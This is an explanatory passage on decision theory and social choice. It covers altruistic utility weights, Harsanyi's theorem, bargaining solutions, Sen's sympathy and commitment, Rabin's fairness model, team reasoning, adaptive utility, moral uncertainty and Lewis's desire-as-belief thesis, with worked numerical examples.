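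Suppose a parent's core preferences rank the park above the museum and the museum above the cinema. The parent gives each option 3, 2 or 1 points for its place in this ranking, does the same for the child's ranking, and chooses the option with the most points.

| | Park | Museum | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's core preferences | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with a child who ranks cinema, park, museum | 5 | 3 | 4 |
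| Total with a child who ranks museum, cinema, park | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The parent takes one child to the park and the other to the museum. This requires only rankings, so nobody has to measure how much a child likes the cinema. But the result depends on which options are available. If the cinema closed, the park and the museum would tie for the second child, even though nobody was going to choose the cinema.

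Dziewulski and Woźny call one parent more altruistic than another if, whatever the child's preferences, the child would prefer the first parent's choices. A parent is altruistic if they are more altruistic than a paternalist with the same core preferences. They prove that this is equivalent to following the Pareto principle, which means that when the parent's core preferences and the child's preferences agree, the parent does what both prefer. This is a weak requirement, since even the paternalist follows any preference that the child shares. The theory also assumes that the parent knows exactly what the child wants.

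### Why utilities share no unit

Dziewulski and Woźny avoid utilities partly because the weight in a formula such as v₁ + av₂ depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The numbers 1 and 7 represent your friend's tastes no better than 10 and 70. If you switched to the larger numbers and kept the weight of 1/2, you would suddenly care ten times as much about her dinner. To keep your preferences the same, you would have to reduce the weight to 1/20. (The product ab would not change, because her weight on your utility would become ten times larger. Whether the two-person equations have a sensible solution therefore does not depend on the units.)

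Knowing another person's preferences perfectly is not enough to compare their utilities with one's own. Narens and Skyrms imagine Adam and Eve, who have this knowledge of each other, deciding who should do the washing. To weigh Adam's loss from doing it against Eve's gain from avoiding it, they need to compare differences in their utilities. But their preferences determine each utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit. The choice of zero doesn't affect these differences, but the choice of unit does, so Eve's gain could look larger or smaller than Adam's loss depending on the units chosen.

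Daniel Hausman goes further in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, arguing that if utility is only an index of where something stands in a person's preference ranking, we cannot say that one person's preferences are better satisfied than another's. Because most moral views need to compare what is good for different people, he doubts that a person's good consists in satisfying their preferences. On his view, we might still be able to compare how well off Adam and Eve are, but not by comparing their utilities.

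People do make such comparisons when they decide how much to give up for each other. Simon and colleagues accept that every model of altruism relies on these comparisons, but they treat them as part of one person's preferences. If you would give up at most 1 unit of your own enjoyment to add 2 units to your friend's, your weight on her utility is 1/2 on those scales. The weight then has a clear meaning, but it measures only how you trade your interests against hers. She may trade them differently without either of you being mistaken.

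### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about someone who has to choose on behalf of a group. It makes two assumptions:

- Every member of the group, and the person choosing, has preferences over lotteries that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the person choosing.

The theorem is that the utility function of the person choosing must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

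W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

If the person choosing also prefers any lottery that is better for some members and worse for none, we can take all the weights to be positive.

A case with two members shows why. Suppose three outcomes give them utilities of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the person choosing values these outcomes at 0, w₁ and w₂. A fourth outcome gives the members (0.3, 0.5). Each member is indifferent between this outcome and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of (0, 0), a 0.3 chance of (1, 0) and a 0.5 chance of (0, 1). The person choosing must then be indifferent too, and so must value the fourth outcome at 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂, the same as the lottery.

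The result looks like utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, but the members' utilities represent their choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off they are. The result also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. If two people bet on a match because each is sure of winning, both prefer to bet, but an onlooker who thinks one of them must be wrong need not approve.

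Fairness is a problem here too. If Ann and Ben would enjoy the treat equally and their utilities have the same weight, Harsanyi's formula gives their mother no reason to toss a coin for it. She could count a fair toss as part of the outcome, as before, but then her utility would depend on something besides the children's utilities, unless the children themselves care about fairness.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, we can divide her weight by 10 and leave every choice the same, so even equal weights mean nothing until we choose the units. Narens and Skyrms describe an earlier idea of Harsanyi's, from 1953, which brings comparisons between people into ordinary expected utility theory by treating them as part of a person's own preferences. But these preferences may differ from person to person.

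### Weights as the result of a bargain

Abram Demski suggests seeing utilitarianism as the natural result of forming coalitions that benefit their members. On this view, the weights on people's utilities can come from an agreement instead of a measurement of how much each person matters. Suppose Mia and Leo are choosing a holiday together, and each gets a utility of 0 if they can't agree.

| | Mia | Leo | Sum | Product |
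|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lake | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| City | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If they add their utilities, the mountains and the lake tie. But the mountains win if Mia doubles all her numbers, and the lake wins if Leo doubles his. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that players can manipulate this sum by rescaling the utilities they declare. For this reason, John Nash and others required that the result of a bargain should not depend on anyone's units.

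Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Under this rule, Mia and Leo go to the lake. Doubling either person's numbers doesn't change the choice, because it doubles every product. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each player should instead get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Mia and Leo would then draw lots, with a 5/6 chance of the lake and a 1/6 chance of the mountains. Mia would expect 6.67 out of a possible 10 and Leo 3.33 out of a possible 5, so each would get two thirds.

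Once Mia and Leo have settled on a bargain, we can work out the weights from it. Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that any Pareto-efficient result maximises some weighted sum of the players' utilities, as long as they can use lotteries. If Mia's weight is 1, the lake has the highest weighted sum when Leo's weight is between 1 and 6. The lottery has the highest only when his weight is exactly 1, and then every other mixture of the lake and the mountains has the same sum. So the weights can describe a bargain without being enough to select it.

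Lloyd Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) gives two purposes for comparing people's utilities, to maximise the total or to share it fairly. Shapley looks for units in which the same outcome does both. If we multiply Leo's utilities by 1.5, the lake gives each person 6 and has the highest total, 12, compared with 10 for the mountains and 7.5 for the city.

Weights derived in this way partly reflect bargaining power. If Mia could get 5 on her own, while Leo would still get 0, Nash's solution would give a 3/8 chance of the mountains and a 5/8 chance of the lake. Mia's expected utility would rise from 6 to 7.5 and Leo's would fall from 4 to 2.5, although neither wants anything different. An agent could reasonably agree to this to secure a joint holiday. But someone who cared about both of them equally would have no obvious reason to help Mia more just because she depended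 less on Leo.

Demski also worries about the incentives a coalition creates. If it takes an equal average of its existing utility function and each newcomer's, the third member to join gets a weight of 1/2, while the first two have 1/4 each. Everyone would then want to join last. The coalition can prevent this by giving all members equal weights each time it grows, but people who already care about others may still lose out. Suppose Mia's utility is v₁ + 1/2 × v₂ because she cares about Leo, and Leo's is just v₂. The sum of their utilities is v₁ + 1.5v₂, so the coalition gives more weight to what Leo wants for himself than to what Mia wants for herself.

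Demski thinks that altruists should not suffer for their altruism. A reader replied that it is correct for Mia to lose out, because she is partly satisfied whenever Leo gets what he wants, and that the bad incentives are a matter for decision theory, not the utility function. The reader is right if the coalition aims to satisfy its members' preferences as they are. But if people can foresee how the coalition will treat them, Mia would have got more of what she originally wanted by not caring about Leo until after she had joined.

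## Do other agents matter in ways that a ranking of outcomes misses?

An agent that gives weight to other people's payoffs can still maximise a single utility function. Amartya Sen argued that people also take account of each other in ways this leaves out. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that people act only from self-interest. Edgeworth didn't believe this of most people he knew, but he thought it close enough to the truth in war and trade. Later economists defended the principle by defining preference so that if you choose x over y, you count as preferring x, and x gets a higher utility. In what Sen called "this enchanted world of definitions", anyone who chooses consistently, even a "raving altruist", maximises their own utility.

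### Sympathy and commitment

Suppose you learn that strangers are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you feel sick, Sen calls your concern sympathy, because their situation affects your own welfare. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls it commitment. Acting from sympathy is egoistic in one sense, since helping the victims also relieves you. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

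One of Sen's examples comes from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is prepared to hang in another man's place. The man's wife assumes that Richard is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her, but he denies both. He tells her that he had no motive and no interest, but that he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it.

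Sen first defined commitment as choosing an option that you believe will give you less personal welfare than another available one. This can exclude people who do their duty but would have felt terrible otherwise, since doing it may also have been best for them. He therefore offered a wider definition, which includes people who would have made the same choice even if it had not been best for them. For example, a committed person would still keep a promise after taking a pill that removed all remorse.

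The first definition also includes too much. Imagine that you visit a sick friend only because seeing her cheer up will please you, although staying at home would have pleased you more. You chose the option with less welfare, but your motive was sympathy. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in your reason for acting, not in how much welfare you expect. You act from commitment if you would have acted for the same reason whatever the effect on your own welfare.

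In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B then asks why A is complaining, since he got the small one. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment.

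Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows this, and Peacock examines the explanation that A is following a norm. A may think that whoever chooses should leave the large apple for the other person. Such a norm limits what each boy may take without ranking the distributions of apples. It would explain why A resents B for choosing an outcome that A would have chosen himself.

Sen accepted that commitment has little influence on most shopping, apart from an occasional boycott. He thought it mattered more for public goods such as street lighting, which people can enjoy without paying. *Amartya Sen's commitments*, an online essay, adds that narrow self-interest poorly explains truth-telling, religious sacrifice and working as hard as one can.

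### Three kinds of self-regard

Richard Dudgeon is a problem for the view that utility measures the agent's own welfare, but not necessarily for the simple model, because a simple utility maximiser can rank outcomes by anything, including whether another man hangs. In 1985 Sen clarified the issue by separating three assumptions that economists tend to conflate.

| Assumption | What it requires | What breaks it |
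|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Your welfare depends only on what you yourself have or consume | Sympathy |
| Self-welfare goal | Your only goal is your own welfare | Commitment to a cause or to other people's welfare |
| Self-goal choice | You choose each act to advance your own goals | Commitment to a rule, or to goals that are not yours |

The friends at dinner, each happier when the other is happy, break only the first assumption. Someone who gives up a pleasant career to fight a disease, expecting to be less happy as a result, breaks the second. All of them can still maximise a utility function, provided we don't read it as a measure of their welfare.

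The third assumption is part of the simple model itself. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Sen's rejection of it made his original criticism more radical. The two aid workers in the prisoner's dilemma, each devoted to a different famine district, would both cooperate if they followed a rule against gaining at each other's expense. But each would then be choosing an act that is worse for their own district, whatever the other does. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen defends the possibility of such rules, arguing that living in a society can give us reasons to consider other people's goals and to follow rules that go beyond pursuing our own goals, even unselfish ones.

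### Can you act on a goal that isn't yours?

Sen gives a more ordinary example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are in the window seat of an aeroplane, enjoying the sun. The passenger beside you asks you to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. You think the game is silly and that he would be better off reading the news, but you lower the shade anyway.

Daniel Hausman would say that you preferred to lower it. In his view, a preference is a ranking that takes everything into account, including commitments. You like sunshine, but you don't want to be rude, and after weighing everything you rank granting the request above refusing it. On this definition, nobody can knowingly choose against their preferences out of commitment, because their preferences already reflect the commitment.

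This works for the aeroplane, but the ranking must cover more than the state of the cabin. If the shade had slipped down, you would have pushed it up again, because you prefer sunshine to shade when nobody has asked you for anything. So your ranking has to distinguish a shade that is down because you granted a request from one that is down by accident. This redescription is reasonable because it also predicts that you will move your bag when he asks.

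On Hausman's definition, we also need to know the players' commitments before we can turn a table of prison terms or sums of money into a table of preferences. If one of the aid workers is committed to cooperating, then on Hausman's view that worker ranks cooperating first, and the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is still valid, but we can't use it to predict what committed people will do. Sen complained that economists expect one ranking to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and moral views. Hausman avoids this problem by using the ranking to describe only choices.

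Philip Pettit accepts that people can adopt unselfish goals, but objects to the idea that they can act on goals that are not their own. If you intentionally advance another person's goal, you seem to have made advancing it one of your goals. Peter and Schmid report that he distinguishes phenomenal desires from non-phenomenal ones. Roughly, you feel a phenomenal desire as a pull towards something, but you can have a non-phenomenal one without feeling anything. You may feel no wish to sit in the shade, but if you decide to lower a window shade, you have a non-phenomenal desire to lower it.

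We can test Pettit's view by asking what else you would do, since people who have a goal usually look for ways to achieve it. If your goal were for your neighbour to play his game, you would lend him your charger when his battery ran low, and be sorry if the program crashed. You might do neither. Pettit could answer that your goal is to be considerate. But you don't walk up and down the aisle looking for requests to grant, as you might if you wanted the flight to contain as much consideration as possible. You pursue your own comfort, but not in ways that your neighbour could reasonably object to.

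Sen is right that the aeroplane passenger is respecting a limit on how they pursue their goals, which is different from having another goal. Pettit is right in the weaker sense that the passenger meant to lower the shade and had a reason to. A theorist who wants a utility function can always get one by subtracting a large amount from every outcome in which the passenger refuses a reasonable request. Maximising that function would lead to the same choices, but the function would represent a limit on the passenger's aims as if it were one of them.

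### When it matters what the other person meant

People also respond to each other's intentions. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games to model this. Payoffs in an ordinary game depend only on the players' actions, but in a psychological game they can also depend on the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In equilibrium, everyone's beliefs are correct and nobody could do better by acting differently.

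"Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality" describes a woman who is going to send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects flowers, she would rather send chocolates, but if he could predict that, he would expect chocolates and she would rather send flowers. The only equilibrium is for her to choose at random, with equal probabilities. No fixed utilities for the two gifts can produce this result, because she could then always send the gift with the higher utility, or always send either one if their utilities were equal.

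Matthew Rabin used this framework in 1993 to model fairness. Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, assumes that people want to help those who are helping them and hurt those who are hurting them. Your utility is

your material payoff + (the other player's kindness to you) × (1 + your kindness to them).

To measure the other player's kindness, we look at the payoffs they could have given you, assuming that you act as you think they expect. The fair payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest of these, except that in finding the lowest we ignore any choice that is worse for one of you and no better for the other. Kindness is then

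(the payoff they mean you to have − the fair payoff) / (the highest − the lowest of all the payoffs they could have given you).

If they could not have affected your payoff, their kindness is 0.

For example, suppose you sell ice cream, and earn $4 if you set up your stall where today's concert is and nothing if you don't. The concert is planned for the park, but your neighbour can pay $1 to have it moved to the square. You go to the square, she has the concert moved there, and you earn $4. She spent the dollar to help you if she thought you would be in the square, but to stop you earning anything if she thought you would be in the park.

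| | She expected you in the square | She expected you in the park |
|---|---|---|
| What she meant you to get by moving the concert | 4 | 0 |
| What she thought you would get if she left it alone | 0 | 4 |
| Fair payoff | 2 | 4 |
| Her kindness | (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 | (0 − 4)/4 = −1 |
| Your utility | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

In the second column, the fair payoff is 4 because moving the concert would have been worse for both of you. Your kindness is 0 in both columns because nothing you did could affect her money. Your actions, her actions and your $4 payoff are the same in both columns, but the outcome is worth 4.5 to you if you think she meant well and 3 if you think she meant ill.

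Baumann and Baumann (2025) point out that the prediction that both players will defect in a prisoner's dilemma is based only on material payoffs. Suppose each point in the earlier table is worth 10 cents, and you think that the other player is going to cooperate and expects you to do the same. Her kindness is 0.5, because she is giving you 30 cents when she could have given you nothing. Cooperating is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.05 to you, and defecting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so you cooperate. If you think that you both expect defection, her kindness is −0.5, and you do better by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. But if a point were worth a dollar, you would defect either way, because the kindness terms don't grow with the stakes.

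A fixed weight of 1/2 on the other player's money made you cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, but Rabin's players do neither when the stakes are low. They also distinguish between people who choose to cooperate and people who have to. If the other player had to cooperate, her kindness would be 0, and you would defect and take the 50 cents.

*On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, reports an experiment in which one player proposed a division of ten points and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. When the proposer kept eight points but could have offered an equal split, about 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer. When the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten, about 9 per cent rejected the same offer.

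We can add beliefs to the description of an outcome, just as we added a friend's tastes. "Earning $4 thanks to a neighbour who meant well" and "earning $4 in spite of a neighbour who meant ill" are then different outcomes. Since complete worlds include what people believe, a simple utility maximiser can rank these outcomes and treat the neighbour's intentions as one more fact it is unsure about. Rabin fixed his formula in advance, so it also makes predictions about other games that could turn out to be wrong.

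This repairs the model for one agent making one decision, but it causes a problem in game theory. Game theorists normally write down the payoffs first and then work out what the players will expect and do. They can't do this in a psychological game, because the payoffs depend on what the players expect. The old difficulty with Savage's theory also remains, because the theory requires the woman to rank an act that surprises the man with flowers even if he was certain they were coming.

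### What should we do?

Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen against Pettit. According to Peter and Schmid, he thinks it makes perfect sense to say that people act on goals that are not their own if the goals are collective ones that belong to a group. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning. The simple game Hi-Lo shows why they thought game theory needed it.

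| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players can't communicate. The usual theory does not imply that both should choose High, though this seems obvious. If p is your probability that the other player will choose High, then High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above 1/3. To find p you have to work out what the other player will do, which depends on what they expect from you. If each of you confidently expects Low, each of you does best by choosing Low, and you are both right. The same is true of High, so both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria.

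Concern for each other does not help, because you both already assign the same utility to every outcome. If you each gave the other's payoff the same weight as your own, the 2s would become 4s and the 1s would become 2s, and the problem would be the same. Rabin's theory also keeps both equilibria. If you each expect the other to choose Low, choosing Low is not unkind, because choosing High would leave you both with nothing.

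One answer, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988, is to add the principle that rational players should choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. This principle selects High, but it does not follow from the assumption that each player makes a best reply. A player who expects the other to choose Low would need a reason to be the only one following the principle. Harsanyi later abandoned it.

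Another answer assumes that you have no idea what the other player will do, and so treat their two choices as equally likely. High then has an expected payoff of 1, and Low 0.5. If the other player thinks you reason like this, their best reply is High, and your best reply to that is also High. In Thomas Schelling's more psychological version, people expect each other to choose High because it stands out as a focal point. These are good explanations of why people choose High, and they use only beliefs and best replies. But the first belief comes from a guess or from psychology, not from the players' knowledge that they are both rational. A committed defender of the standard theory can accept this and reply that a theory of rationality was never meant to predict what other people will do.

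Team reasoners each ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" They rank the possible combinations of actions and do their own part in the best one. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose High, and neither player has to predict the other's choice to find it. Each still needs some assurance that the other is reasoning in the same way, which Sugden makes a condition of having a reason to do one's part. Bacharach thought that people slip into thinking as "we" when they notice that they share an interest none of them can secure alone, and he allowed for uncertainty about whether others will do so too.

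The two approaches can give different advice. Take the earlier stag hunt, with 4 each for a shared stag and 3 for a hare. If you treat the other hunter's choices as equally likely, the stag is worth only 2, because you get nothing if you hunt it alone, so you hunt the hare. A team that wants the highest total would prefer both to hunt the stag. Now suppose each hunter independently has a probability ω of reasoning as a team member, and otherwise hunts a hare. If team reasoners hunt the stag, the expected total is

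8ω² + 3 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 6ω + 8ω²,

which exceeds the 6 they would get from two hares only if ω is above 3/4. A team reasoner who doubts the other hunter therefore hunts a hare too. But if both are sure that they are reasoning as a team, they will hunt the stag, whereas two ordinary maximisers who are sure of each other's rationality could still end up with hares.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who reason as a team and want the highest total will both cooperate, since this yields 6, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Each player then chooses the act that is worse by their own utility function, given what the other does, which is a clear case of abandoning self-goal choice. Hausman could reply that such a player really prefers to cooperate, and that we should change the numbers in the table to reflect this.

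That reply works less well for Hi-Lo, where the numbers already describe what both players want. Suppose we add a bonus to your utility for doing your part by choosing High. If the bonus is below 1, both choosing Low is still an equilibrium. If it is above 1, you will choose High even when you are certain that the other player will choose Low, and get nothing when you could have had 1. A sensible team reasoner would not choose High in that case, because the two players would not be acting as a team.

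## Can an agent be unsure of its own utility function?

The simple model allows an agent to be unsure what will happen, but not how good each outcome would be. People are often unsure about both. You may know what is in an unfamiliar dish and not know whether you will like it. Herbert Simon wrote that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) adds that companies would have little reason to hand out free samples if customers already knew how much they liked a new product.

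### Your tastes as an unknown fact

The standard solution is to treat what an agent would value as one more fact that it doesn't know. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed this approach, called adaptive utility, in 1975. The agent considers several candidate utility functions, gives each a probability of being its true one, and ranks options by their average utility across the candidates. Houlding calls the unknown fact the agent's state of mind, to distinguish it from the state of nature, which determines what will happen. The agent cannot choose its state of mind, and experience does not change it. It only learns more about preferences it already had.

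Imagine choosing between two jobs. Job B is much like your present one, and you know that it is worth 4 to you. You know what the work in job A involves, but not whether it would suit you. You think there is a 0.6 chance that it is worth 10 to you and a 0.4 chance that it is worth 0. If you have to choose now, job A is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

so you take it. But if you can try job A first, at no cost, you will keep it if it suits you and otherwise take job B. This is worth

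0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6,

so the trial is worth 1.6. An agent that took job A's utility to be a known 6 would make the same choice today, but it would see no value in the trial, because it would think it had nothing to learn. Houlding points out that uncertainty about utility never affects a single choice, since only the average matters. It makes a difference when the agent can learn something before choosing again.

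It can even be best to start with the option that looks worse. Say the chance that job A suits you is only 0.3, the utilities are per year, and you will work for two years. Job B yields 8 over the two years. Job A yields only 3 on average in the first year, but you will then know whether to stay or switch to job B, so the second year is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The total is 8.8, so starting with job A is better. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such exploration as an investment whose return is information. Some evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. According to Houlding, Erdem and Keane studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which people try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they consider only the next purchase.

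Cyert and DeGroot also hoped to explain the choices people make between Allais's lotteries in this way. Houlding objects that you learn nothing about what you like from being offered two lotteries.

Adaptive utility keeps most of the simple model. We can count your tastes as part of the outcome, so that "job A, which suits me" is worth 10 and "job A, which doesn't suit me" is worth 0. You are then unsure which outcome you will get, but you know what each is worth. However, the utility function now covers combinations of outcomes and tastes, and it is less clear where its numbers come from.

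### Why the candidates need a common scale

Each candidate utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. In the first job example, one candidate gives job A 10 and job B 4, and the other gives job A 0 and job B 4. If we multiply the second function by 3, it still represents the same preferences, but it now gives job B 12. Job A is still worth 6 on average, but job B is now worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2, so you should take job B, even though neither your probabilities nor your possible tastes have changed. The same difficulty arises when comparing two people's utilities, except that here both people are possible versions of you.

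Craig Boutilier solved the problem for cases in which every candidate utility function has the same best and worst outcomes. We can then assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 on every candidate. Houlding thinks this condition excludes too many cases. If you don't know whether you prefer apples or bananas, one candidate may rank apples first and another last.

Houlding's own method ranks pairs of an outcome and a state of mind, such as eating a banana as someone who loves bananas. You compare each pair with a gamble between the best pair and the worst one, as von Neumann and Morgenstern compared coffee with a gamble between tea and milk. Houlding admits that nobody could play these gambles, because you can't choose your tastes. He suggests that describing a state of mind in familiar terms may help, for instance as one in which "bananas are just as nice as my favourite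 food".

Such a description puts the candidate utility functions on a common scale if each of two familiar things has the same value under every candidate, because two fixed points determine a zero and a unit. In the job example, the fixed points could be job B and being out of work. This assumption is reasonable when you are unsure about a job or a fruit. It is harder to defend when the candidates are rival views about what matters in life, because there may be nothing that has the same value under all of them.

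### The same problem in ethics

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider people who are unsure which moral theory is true. One theory might count only happiness and another might also count rights, and neither specifies how to compare its values with the other's. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right way to choose depends on how much information the theories provide. A theory may only rank options, or it may also measure how much better one option is than another, and these measurements may or may not be comparable across theories.

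For theories that measure distances but share no scale, they defend variance voting in the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*. Variance is a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. You rescale each theory so that its values have the same variance, and then average them using your probabilities for the theories. In this example, you give theory 1 a probability of 0.6 and theory 2 a probability of 0.4:

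| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Option Y | 8 | 80 | 36.8 | 8 |
| Option Z | 0 | 100 | 40 | 4 |

Without rescaling, theory 2 determines the choice because its numbers are larger. Variance voting divides theory 2's numbers by 10, and option Y wins as a compromise that both theories rate highly. My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory you find most likely, selects option X. The Borda Rule, which gives each option points for its place in each theory's ranking, also selects option X, because it ignores how close option Y comes to the top. Ted Lockhart proposed making the distance between the best and the worst option the same for every theory. This selects option Y here, but the scale then depends only on the two extremes. MacAskill and colleagues reject both the Borda Rule and Lockhart's principle for theories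 of this kind. They also discuss whether to measure the variance over the options at hand or over all possible decisions.

Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that if you avoid comparing theories, you can make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory you take seriously. Suppose you find two theories equally likely, and a debate tomorrow will leave you slightly more confident in one of them, with equal chances for each. You will then be able to do something that is a gain of 1 according to the theory you favour after the debate and a loss of 10 according to the other. If you rescale the theories separately for each choice, the gap between acting and doing nothing will be the same size in both, so you will follow the more likely theory and act. Seen from today, this plan has an equal chance of gaining 1 or losing 10 according to each theory,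 which is an average loss of 4.5. You could avoid that loss by resolving now to do nothing. This is a reason to compare the theories, although preferences alone do not supply the scale needed to do so.

### Could you know every physical fact and still be unsure what is good?

Your tastes are presumably facts about your brain, so a complete physical description of the world would settle whether job A suits you. Moral questions may be different. Two people could agree on every physical fact about a caged hen and still disagree about how much her suffering matters. Reductive utility implies that a complete physical description leaves no uncertainty about value, so these two people just have different utility functions, and someone torn between their views has no further fact to discover.

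The framework in Stefánsson and Bradley's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) does leave room for such a fact. Each possibility pairs a factual world, which settles all the physical facts, with an evaluative world, which settles what is good given those facts. You could be certain of the factual world and still give a probability of 0.7 to evaluative worlds in which the hen's suffering matters greatly. This suits Jeffrey's theory, in which claims about value can also count as events. We can use the framework to model uncertainty about value consistently, but it doesn't establish that there are objective facts about value. Someone who thinks that goodness depends on an agent's considered desires could use it too, and a reductionist would reply that those desires are also physical facts.

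### Lewis on desire as belief

If "A is good" is an event, it would be natural to think that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes that A is good. David Lewis called this the Desire-as-Belief thesis. With desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, it requires that for every event A,

Des(A) = P(A is good).

Lewis associated the thesis with opponents of Hume, who held that no belief requires a corresponding desire. In papers of 1988 and 1996 he argued that the thesis conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. His simplest argument has four steps:

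1. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
2. The thesis should still hold after you learn A, so Des(A) must also equal P(A is good | A).
3. Therefore P(A is good) = P(A is good | A), which means that A's truth is no evidence about its goodness.
4. Ordinary learning can make this equation false.

For instance, you might think there is a 50% chance that your town will build a bypass and a 50% chance that a bypass would be good, and that the two are independent. A reliable friend then tells you that either the town will build the bypass or it would be good to build it, or both.

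| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good to build | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, but not good to build | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but good to build | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and not good to build | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the bypass is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability that it is good given that the town builds it is still 1/2. If Invariance is true, you can no longer satisfy the thesis, even though you have only updated your beliefs in the standard way.

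If Lewis's argument ruled out every close connection between desires and beliefs about value, an agent unsure of its utility function could not decide how much to want something by estimating how good it is.

### Three replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that you should desire things in proportion to their expected goodness, not to your confidence that they are good. In symbols, Des(A) is the sum of i × P(the world is good to degree i | A) over all degrees i. You made this calculation for job A, which you desired to degree 6 because it had a 0.6 chance of being good to degree 10. Broome thinks followers and opponents of Hume can both accept this, since they disagree only about what makes a world good.

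Stefánsson and Bradley show why degrees of goodness are necessary. In their example, two friends fall overboard, and you are almost certain, say with probability 0.95, that saving either one would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the original thesis requires a probability of about 1.9 that saving both would be good.

They also reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, an event's desirability is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be, with 0 for no news. Suppose that surviving the day is 10 units better than dying. If you think your chances are even, survival has a desirability of 5 and death has a desirability of −5. If you are 90 per cent sure of surviving, the numbers are 1 and −9. Once you are certain of surviving, news of your survival is worth 0 because you already expect it, though you value your life as much as before.

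Lewis defended Invariance by considering completely specific possibilities, each of which includes a hypothesis about what is good. He argued that his own beliefs about goodness could not affect how he valued these possibilities. For example, he would highly value one in which pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer terribly, although he gave it almost no probability. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this argument works only if the possibilities include claims about their own goodness. You can believe that rain would be good without having any view on whether it would be good for rain to be good.

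Broome's formula seems to bring Invariance back, since learning A does not change any probability conditional on A. Stefánsson and Bradley solve this by letting the meaning of "good to degree 5" change. Zero is set at what you already expect, so "good to degree 5" means roughly "5 better than I expect". When your expectations rise, fewer worlds meet that description, although you may still rank the worlds as before.

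Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proofs but point out that he assumes "A is good" always stands for the same proposition, whoever considers it. On some theories it doesn't. If calling something good means that you approve of it, what you are claiming depends on your attitudes and may change with them. Lewis had anticipated this escape and called it "too easy", because for almost any desire one can find a proposition with a matching probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that the proposition need not be arbitrary. For example, many people already think the right act is the one that produces the most good on average by the agent's own probabilities, which makes rightness depend on the agent's beliefs.

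This escape is less useful to someone who is unsure what is good. If goodness is only what you approve of, then being unsure what is good means being unsure of your own attitudes, as in the case of job A. Broome's formula allows for both this uncertainty and uncertainty about objective value, and doesn't require us to choose between them.

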